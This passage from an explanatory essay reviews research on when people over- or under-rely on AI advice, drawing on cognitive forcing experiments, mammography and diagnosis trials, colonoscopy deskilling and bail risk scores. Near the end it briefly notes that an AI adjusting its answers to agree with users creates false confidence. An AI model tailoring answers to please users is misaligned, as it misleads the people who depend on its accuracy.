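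People may also accept wrong advice partly because they get no feedback. Steyvers and Kumar describe evidence that, without feedback, people judge an adviser by the cases where they are confident of the answer themselves. For example, a radiologist who sees the program miss an obvious tear will be warier of it on the next blurred scan. But this only works if people know some of the answers, and the film questions were so obscure that most participants probably knew very few.

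Finally, accepting most advice is reasonable when an adviser is usually right and its mistakes are hard to spot. I expect this explains a good part of the two 2026 results, but not all of them. In both sets of experiments, people did better against wrong advice when money was at stake, so effort must have played a part too, at least for some of them.

### The opposite mistake

People also reject good advice. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred to rely on human judgment, even though the algorithm was more accurate on average. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. A common explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so they react strongly to their errors.

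Steyvers and Kumar point out that participants in these experiments decided only once whether to hand over the task and never learned the consequences. Such a design can show a general preference, but not whether people would use an algorithm's advice selectively. In later experiments with many decisions, people took account of their own confidence, the AI's confidence and its overall accuracy, and in one case their strategy was close to the best possible. Preferences also depend on the task. People favour human judgment in moral dilemmas where lives are at stake, but prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's when guessing someone's weight from a photograph.

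Whether people trust an AI too much or too little may depend less on their attitude to machines than on whether they already have a view of their own. The radiologists who gave an AI's evidence only a quarter of its proper weight knew a great deal about X-rays, while most of the people who accepted almost any answer about a film had no answer of their own. Marcoccia and colleagues note that, in research on advice generally, people who already have an estimate tend to move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's.

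### Making people think first

If people accept wrong advice because they haven't thought about the question, a system could make them think before it shows its answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. One design required people to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds, and the third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The study compared these designs with two that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

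| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people think first reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points, a small to medium effect (0.36 standard deviations). The three designs worked about equally well. But on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy also hardly changed. Judging from the averages, accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from roughly 72 to 67 percent, which cancelled most of the gain. In Guo and colleagues' terms, people may have relied on the AI less without becoming much better at spotting its mistakes.

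People also found the three designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), and those who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. A company that chose between designs by asking its users would therefore probably pick one that offered less protection. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. This was true for the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, but the benefit for finding the ingredient itself was nearly the same for everyone.

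The evidence for longer work with language models is weaker. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 214 people were given five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the five. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if one of its steps changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

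None of the three designs led to significantly less over-reliance than asking no questions. The paper concludes that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but they did so only in comparison with the what-if questions, which participants thought were more helpful. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the group that looked for assumptions was less accurate than the control group. With only 45 to 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no good reason to add such questions to a writing tool.

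### Making mistakes easier to see

Vasconcelos et al. tried to make the AI's suggestions easier to check instead. For some of their 340 participants, the suggestion came with a highlighted path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the line. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes, presumably because people could already check the answer easily.

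This result helps explain why the explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* didn't improve accuracy. Evaluating an argument for an answer to a law school question takes nearly as much work as answering the question. Checking a highlighted path is much easier than solving the maze, and the path was also guaranteed to expose every mistake. Explanations from language models don't have this guarantee, because a model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. The remedy is most promising for tasks where an answer is hard to find but easy to verify, such as finding the sentence in a long contract that supports a claim.

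The inconsistencies studied in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* might help with other tasks. The paper suggests that software could detect contradictions in a model's answer and highlight them for the reader, but this would not help when an answer is consistent and wrong.

### Warnings and stated uncertainty

A warning is the easiest remedy to add. Bo and colleagues compared plain advice from GPT-4o with three other ways of presenting it. In their experiment, 400 people each answered two law school questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Some saw a disclaimer that encouraged them to verify the advice. Others saw highlighting on the words the model was least certain about, or an "implicit answer", which gave guidance but left them to work out the conclusion.

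The disclaimer, the implicit answer and the highlighting could all reduce over-reliance, but mostly because people followed the advice less, whether it was right or wrong. Only the disclaimer helped people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, and only on the law school questions. The implicit answer made people better at keeping their own right answers, but they took significantly more time. The highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and people liked it less. This may be because it shows the model's confidence in each word, which isn't the same as its confidence that the answer is right.

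People's confidence was also a poor guide, generally increasing more when they chose wrongly between their own answer and the model's than when they chose correctly. Each person answered only four questions, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped noticing the disclaimer after a week.

### Paying for accuracy

In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, paying participants made them less inclined to consult the AI and raised accuracy among those with access to it from 7–11 percent to 14–17 percent, still far below the accuracy of people without it. When they reminded participants of the payments before every question, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2 to 8 percent with the AI and from 32 to 41 percent without it. Judging by the averages, people in that experiment lost about 6 cents per question with the AI and half a cent without it. Larger sums might have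 made participants more careful.

Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback in their third experiment, which had 450 participants. Half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice when they consulted the AI | 88% | 92% |
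| Rejected wrong advice when they consulted the AI | 20% | 42% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 69% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Accuracy on a puzzle without the AI | 42% | 64% |

Unlike most of the other remedies, this one made people more likely to accept right advice and to reject wrong advice, so it reduced discrimination loss rather than just making them warier. We can't tell from the experiment whether the payment or the feedback was responsible. People also seem to have become better at the puzzles themselves (last row), perhaps because they tried harder or realised that the obvious answers were wrong.

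Even with payment and feedback, people gained nothing from the AI overall. They solved 63 percent of the puzzles when it was available and 64 percent when it wasn't. The AI was right on about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, so someone who always knew whether to believe it could have solved about 82 percent.

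## What happens in hospitals and courts?

Showing complementarity requires measuring the person's accuracy alone, the AI's accuracy alone, and the accuracy of the two together. The experiment with 227 radiologists measured all three, partly because it used past patients' cases, so nobody's treatment depended on the answers. Studies of working hospitals and courts usually lack at least one of these measurements.

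### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to one in which an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

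Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds. The previous screening either missed them or took place before they were visible.

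| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found more cancers without increasing false alarms, and it cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common, but the 95 percent confidence interval ranged from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase.

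Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so the rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent does not mean that the AI mostly caught cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next screening. The other 1.2 may be cancers that the next round would have caught or that would never have caused harm, and some may be due to chance. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of harmless cancers found.

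MASAI shows that one workflow is better than another, but it can't show complementarity, because the trial had no group in which the AI read the mammograms alone. The radiologists in the AI-supported group made the results worse if the AI alone would have found 85 percent of the cancers with as few false alarms, and better if it would have found only 70 percent. The trial also changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so it can't separate the two effects.

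A British study of a different AI, made by Google, did measure an AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) used 115,973 past mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. The AI found 54.1 percent of the cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. It also raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed, so the two made partly different errors. When the researchers simulated replacing the second radiologist with the AI, detection rose by 17.7 percent. But a simulation can't show how radiologists would respond to the AI's opinion. The researchers also had to adjust the AI's cut-off to the new images when they ran it at 12 working sites.

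### Physicians with language models

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) made all three comparisons in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023, they gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

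Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4, so they did not simply ignore it. The study of diagnosis collectives suggests that they also had something to contribute, since using a formula to combine a physician's answers with a language model's improved on every model in that study.

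GPT-4's 92 percent score, however, probably exaggerates its advantage in diagnosis. The final diagnosis was worth only two points per case, and physicians lost points for leaving out evidence that a model can list in seconds. A researcher had also refined the model's prompt in advance, while the physicians wrote their own. The model answered only six cases, three times each.

A later trial was more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients in five written cases, again with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. The extra time may partly explain this augmentation.

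Other researchers have changed the tool. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) describes a trial of a custom version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) covers a voice assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient. The second paper supports the view that the benefit depends on how advice fits into a physician's reasoning as well as on the model, but also reports signs of over-reliance.

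### Errors planted in the advice

Two trials in Pakistan tested what physicians do when a language model is wrong. The first, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They could all consult ChatGPT-4o's advice on six cases. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians.

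Physicians given the faulty advice scored 73.3 percent for their reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, those given faulty advice did not simply accept it, because they still chose the right diagnosis in about 62 percent of the cases with planted errors.

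The paper attributes the loss to automation bias, its term for over-reliance on AI. But the comparison group had correct advice on every case, and no group worked without AI. A physician who ignored all the faulty advice would also score lower than one with good advice, just because they had less help. So the trial can't show how much worse the physicians did than they would have alone.

Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 mammograms with and without an AI. Among cancers that the AI missed, they typically found 71 percent without it and 39 percent with it, although the test contained far more such cancers than real screening would. In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Some of what looks like excessive trust in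 machines may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice.

The second Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy for automation bias. It gave 72 trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with errors planted in the advice for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, along with a score and a red, amber or green light for each piece of advice. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

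The nudge, as Qazi and colleagues call it, also gave physicians new information, because the scores and lights came from three language models of different families. It may work less well outside the trial, where errors aren't planted by a human. Other models had a good chance of detecting the planted errors, but Kim and colleagues found that when a model makes a mistake of its own, other models often make the same one. The light might then be green despite the error.

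None of these trials used the leading models of late 2026. Better models raise the score a team has to beat, and on the cases used by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 already scored high enough to leave a team little room to do better. In the Pakistani trials, the researchers made half of the advice wrong on purpose, so a newer model would not have changed that share. These trials are still useful evidence of how physicians respond to wrong answers, but they don't measure how often current models give them. If errors become rare, physicians will get less practice at spotting them.

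### Do doctors lose skill?

Working with an AI may change how accurate people are without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that had begun using an AI to spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 colonoscopies performed without the AI.

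The fall is too large to be due to chance alone, but the patients had also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were also somewhat younger. The researchers adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into two groups, under 60 and 60 or older.

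In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, which is also below the earlier 28.4 percent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that lost skill could explain this, and that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with unaided doctors whose skill it had weakened. But the numbers would be the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas and the AI helped a little.

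Even a real decline might not mean the doctors had become worse overall. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have moved their attention from scanning for growths to tasks the AI doesn't do, such as making sure the whole bowel wall is visible. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues call their own findings hypothesis-generating.

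Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI. This table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
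| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. The less experienced doctors seemed to improve because the three who had found growths least often at the start did very few colonoscopies in the last period. That improvement disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. For experienced doctors, the trial can't rule out a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline, and some improvement among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas. That study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI.

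### The outcomes nobody sees

In the United States, a judge often decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score and a recommendation based on it. The score is meant to predict whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and a formula calculates it from facts such as age and past convictions.

To find out whether judges improve on these recommendations, researchers need to know which defendants would get into trouble if released, but they can see this only for those whom judges did release. Suppose the formula recommends releasing 100 people, and a judge releases 80 of them, 8 of whom get into trouble. If the formula had made the decisions, the number could have been anywhere from 8 to 28, depending on how many of the 20 she detained would have got into trouble. If she detained those 20 because she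 noticed something worrying, it would be a mistake to assume that they would have behaved like the 80 she released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, deal with this by comparing judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where cases go to judges more or less at random. Their method has three steps:

1. Take defendants with low risk scores and compare strict judges with lenient ones. If judges who release 70, 80 and 90 percent of them see trouble from 10, 11 and 12 percent of those released, the trend suggests that releasing everyone would lead to trouble from about 13 percent.
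2. Repeat this for many cut-offs, to estimate how much trouble would follow if the formula released everyone below each one.
3. Compare each judge with the formula at the cut-off where it would release the same share of defendants.

The third step keeps judges from looking worse than the formula just because they are more lenient. The extrapolation in the first step is an assumption, but the researchers calculate that without using the random assignment of cases, the share of judges who do worse than the formula could be anything from 0 to 98 percent.

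### When judges overrule the score

With this method, Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the formula when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised the share of released defendants who got into trouble by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release against the formula's advice.

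The other 10 percent of judges beat the formula. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The study can't show whether they achieved complementarity, because every judge saw the scores, so nobody knows how well these judges would have done without them. It does show that a single rule about overrides for all judges would either permit many bad overrides or prevent some good ones.

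*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. The judge then either released the defendant without a deposit or required cash bail.

Random assignment makes it possible to compare the judge's errors with and without the tool, even though some outcomes are missing. Imagine 100 cases in each group:

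| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released without deposit, no trouble | 60 | 62 |
| Released without deposit, trouble | 15 | 14 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 24 |

Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would cause no trouble if released. If the judge with the tool releases two more of these people, she must require cash bail from two fewer. She also makes one fewer mistaken release, so the tool prevents three errors per 100 cases. We can calculate this without knowing the total number of errors. For the tool alone, the method gives only a range, because nobody knows what would have happened to the people whom the judge did not release but the tool would have.

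In the real data, the tool made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in 30 percent of cases when the judge hadn't seen them and in 25 percent when the judge had. The tool alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. A language model alone also did worse than the judge. These results are interim, but they fit Dyevre's (2026) review, *Man and Machine*, which finds that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

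The two studies seem to disagree about whether judges are better than formulas because they compare different things. Angelova and colleagues make the formula exactly as lenient as the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate the tool by its own recommendations, which were stricter than the judge's decisions. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge deciding without the tool required it in 25 percent. Only about 5 percent of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. If that is close to the true risk, the tool would make more errors than the judge on this measure even if it ranked defendants perfectly by risk. The Dane County result is therefore a good reason not to follow this tool's recommendations automatically, but it is weak evidence that the judge is better at telling who is dangerous.

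### Good and bad reasons to overrule

A judge may know something the formula doesn't, like Meehl's observer who has heard about the professor's broken leg. Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a second formula that predicted each judge's decisions from the facts available to the original one. The better judges outperformed the formula that imitated them, so whatever else they were using seems to have helped, while the weaker judges did worse than the formula that imitated them. When asked what mattered to them, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

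Judges might also have aims other than prediction. For example, a judge might knowingly release a slightly riskier defendant who has a sick parent to care for. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fair to evaluate their decisions by how accurately they predict it. The results were also similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. At sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims, the same test could count a reasonable decision as an error.

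Judges sometimes use algorithmic advice for aims that have more to do with themselves than with the defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct hardly changed. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of courtrooms, similarly reports that judges under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny cited scores selectively to justify harsher decisions.

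Recommendations can also make judges more lenient. Albright compared Kentucky cases with and without recommendations and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime. If so, judges can follow an AI more often without trusting its predictions more.

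## Does an AI that errs differently deserve less trust?

People who trust a system expect it to do well where its failure would leave them worse off. A judge who follows a risk score to avoid blame relies on it but may not trust it.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) sets out when trust in an AI is warranted. In its account, trust in an AI is always trust that it will do something specific, such as read knee scans accurately or treat patients of different races alike. An AI is trustworthy for a purpose if it is capable of serving that purpose, and trust is warranted if it results from that capability.

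Suppose a radiologist trusts a program because its display looks polished. She may well be right to, since companies that can afford good displays can often afford good programs too. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows that such trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Hers isn't warranted, because she would trust the program just as much if someone secretly made it less accurate. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing for this by measuring people's trust, making the AI better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it is warranted.

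Xu, Bikakis and colleagues write that models better aligned with humans are "inherently more trustworthy", which suggests that an AI that makes different mistakes from people deserves less trust. They cite this view more than they defend it. The natural argument for it is that people can predict the mistakes they would make themselves. But people are also unlikely to catch those mistakes, which is an argument against it.

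### What a shared answer is worth

The second argument is easier to put into numbers. We can calculate how likely the radiologist and the program are to be right when they agree, in World A and in World B.

| | World A: independent errors | World B: overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Scans on which they agree | 71 | 91 |
| Shared answer is right | 68 (96%) | 78 (86%) |
| Scans on which they disagree | 29 | 9 |
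| Program is right when they disagree | 17 (59%) | 7 (78%) |

The program alone is right 85 percent of the time. In World B, that rises by less than one percentage point when the radiologist agrees with it, so a patient who asked her for a second opinion would learn almost nothing from her agreement. In World A, the program is right 96 percent of the time when she agrees. When the two give the same answer, it is wrong one time in 24 in World A and one time in seven in World B.

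However, the radiologist and the program disagree three times as often in World A as in World B. If the hospital sends every disputed scan to a specialist who reads 95 percent of them correctly, World A ends up with about 96 correct answers and World B with about 87, but World A needs 20 more specialist readings. Without a specialist, the radiologist in World A has to settle 29 disputes herself, and the program is right in only 59 percent of them, so its answers give her little guidance.

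If she never learns the true answers, she can't tell from any single scan which situation she is in. But she can count how often the program agrees with her, and if their errors are independent, frequent agreement is evidence that the program is accurate. A program with accuracy *a* would agree with her on 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) of the scans, so agreement on 71 percent implies that the program is 85 percent accurate.

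In World B, the same formula implies an accuracy of 118 percent, which is impossible. Even a perfect program would agree with her only on the 80 scans she reads correctly, so agreement on 91 means they share at least 11 mistakes (the actual number is 13). She can work out that minimum from the agreement count and her own accuracy. Above 80 scans, more agreement is a warning rather than a good sign.

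### The case for familiar mistakes

Predictability still matters a great deal. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time, no better than guessing, but is much more likely to be right on some kinds of cases than on others. Someone who knows which kinds can trust its answers on those cases. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means knowing what separates its right answers from its wrong ones, not just believing that it performs well overall.

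Researchers call a person's knowledge of when an AI is likely to fail a mental model of the AI. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) cites 2019 work by Bansal and colleagues in which feedback on individual cases helped people gain this knowledge. People have much of it from the start if the AI makes the same mistakes they do. For example, a radiologist who often misreads blurred scans will know to doubt a program's readings of them if it makes the same errors.

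But she can't do much with this knowledge by herself. In World B, she would correctly read only 2 of the 15 scans that the program gets wrong, so even if she knew which 15 they were, she could raise the total correct only from 85 to 87 without another test.

Suppose that in World A all 15 of the program's errors are on knees with metal implants, which are no harder for her to read than other knees. The program will seem erratic until she notices the pattern. She can then read the implant cases herself, getting 12 of the 15 right, and follow the program on everything else. The total is 97, the same as for the perfect chooser, and she never has to judge a disagreement. The argument from predictability therefore supports preferring errors that people can predict, which need not be errors that people would make. These two kinds of error coincide mainly when people have had no chance to learn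 the program's pattern.

A better reason to worry about strange mistakes is that some may do far more harm than ordinary ones, and accuracy figures don't reflect this. If a program makes a bizarre mistake on one scan in 1,000, and each does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary misreading, together they do as much harm as ordinary misreadings on 10 percent of scans. Hospitals have also designed their safeguards around human mistakes. A surgeon may be ready for a report that misses a small tear, but not for one that describes the wrong joint.

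On the other hand, bizarre mistakes are often easy to spot. In Xu, Bikakis and colleagues' example of the misread bears, anyone who glances at the photograph can see that a bear is not a book, whereas a blurry bear might pass for a cat. The system that mistakes bears for books may well be safer if a person checks every answer, but the one that mistakes them for cats is probably safer if the AI acts alone, as it does under deferral in every case it doesn't pass to a person.

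### When can people learn strange mistakes?

The radiologist could learn about the implants only because she can see them. If the program failed because of a pattern of noise that people can't see, experience would teach her that it sometimes fails, but not when. She would then depend on the program's confidence being low in those cases.

She also needs to find out which answers were wrong. Lu and Yin point out that this can take years in college admissions or long-term investment. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) adds that feedback from one set of data can be unreliable when the AI is used on different data. If the hospital bought a new scanner, for example, the radiologist's mental model of the program might be out of date.

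Rare mistakes are especially hard to learn to recognize. If a program makes a particular kind of mistake on one scan in 1,000, a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day will meet it about once every 20 working days. She would need about five months to see five examples, even if someone told her the true answer every time, and the developer might well update the program before then. Twenty radiologists who pooled their cases would collect five examples in a week. The job of learning an AI's strange mistakes therefore falls more to hospitals and developers than to individual doctors.

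### People judge an AI by whether it agrees with them

Lu and Yin tested how people decide how much to rely on an AI when they don't know how well it performs. In their first experiment, 301 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again, then saw a model's prediction and predicted again.

People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases and mostly agreed with each other, but the majority had been wrong on six of them. Different participants saw different models, which were all right on 14 of the 20 cases but differed in how often they agreed with the majority. The table, calculated from the published design, shows how useful each model would have been to someone who always gave the majority's answer.

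| How often the model agreed with the majority | Shared answers that were right | Right if a perfect chooser picked between them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 |
| 14 of 20 | 11 of 14 | 17 |
| 8 of 20 | 8 of 8 | 20 |

The model that always agreed with the majority could not have corrected any of the majority's mistakes. The model that agreed least was right every time the majority was wrong, so whenever it agreed with the majority, the answer was right.

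Participants got no feedback on these cases. They then judged ten harder ones, on which all the models made the same predictions. When the model's prediction differed from theirs, participants whose model had agreed with them most on the earlier cases switched to its answer more often than those whose model had agreed least, by about half a standard deviation. They relied on it more both when it was right and when it was wrong, and thought it was more accurate, more competent and easier to understand.

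Some of this trust was unwarranted by the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, because it changed while the model's accuracy stayed the same. Lu and Yin warn that people who are unaware of their own biases may rely too much on models that share them and too little on models that could correct them. That danger is real, but the participants' method was not foolish. Agreement on questions we are sure about is normally decent evidence that an adviser is competent, but the researchers had deliberately included cases where confident people were wrong.

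In the second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that their model had been right on either 50 or 80 percent of them. Those with the more accurate model relied on it more, by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect. If anything, people relied slightly less on an accurate model that had often agreed with them. Lu and Yin suggest that people began to doubt themselves when a model disagreed with them and still turned out to be accurate. But people who look only at overall accuracy will miss the difference between Worlds A and B.

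The third experiment, the most relevant to strange mistakes, varied whether people were confident on the cases where the model agreed or disagreed with them, again without feedback. Among people who mostly agreed with the model when they were confident, those who also disagreed with it when confident relied on it less later, by a little under 0.3 standard deviations. Lu and Yin think people treat confident disagreements as signs of obvious mistakes. If so, an AI that fails on cases people find easy will lose their trust quickly, even if it is very good at the cases they find hard.

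### A later test

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found much weaker effects. The researchers asked 493 online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again within three years. In the first phase, ten of the 15 cases were hard ones on which two equally accurate models disagreed. By choosing which model's prediction to show, the researchers could make the advice match the participant's answer on nine, five or one of these ten.

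In the second phase, everyone saw predictions from the same model. More agreement in the first phase had little effect on how much participants relied on this model. Without feedback, people who had seen medium agreement switched to the model's answer about 9 percentage points more often than those who had seen low agreement, but high agreement did not increase switching further. Fogliato and colleagues say small effects and a limited sample might explain the lack of clear results.

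This isn't necessarily a failed replication, because the researchers varied agreement on cases where people were unsure, whereas Lu and Yin's first experiment varied it on cases where people were confident. The researchers also showed participants the model's probabilities and explained that the model was well calibrated. Information about performance removed the effect in Lu and Yin's second experiment, so this explanation may have weakened it here.

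Agreement with the model made people more confident when they had no feedback. Those who saw a medium level of agreement rated their confidence 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those who saw little, and a high level may have added a bit more. But agreement on the hard cases was no evidence that participants were right, because the researchers had chosen the model to match whatever the participant said, and participants were right on only 45 percent of those cases. Any AI that adjusts its answers to suit the user could create the same false confidence.

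### Advisers that err like people

Lu and Yin varied how often a model agreed with people, which changed how many errors the model and people shared. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, varied the errors directly. The 596 people in their main experiment got advice from equally accurate machines whose errors were human-like, random, or unlike human errors. People thought the machines with human-like errors were more accurate and more predictable. They also accepted advice that contradicted their own judgment 43 percent of the time when it came from a machine with human-like errors, compared with 26 percent when it came from one with errors unlike theirs.

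If the radiologist accepted 43 percent of the contradictory advice in World B and 26 percent in World A, she would change about four answers in World B and between seven and eight in World A, because World A has many more disagreements. The program with different errors would therefore influence her more overall, even though she would accept a smaller share of its contradictory advice.

Whether a program that errs differently would help her more depends on how well she can tell good advice from bad. If she changes her answers without any sense of which advice is right, she gains 43 percent of the program's five-point advantage in World B, where it errs as she does, and 26 percent in World A, where it errs differently. She would then be right on about 82 scans in World B and 81 in World A, so the World B program would be slightly more useful. If she changes only her wrong answers, she would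 be right on about 84 in World B and between 87 and 88 in World A. An AI with different errors is the better adviser only for people who can recognise good advice or have help doing so.

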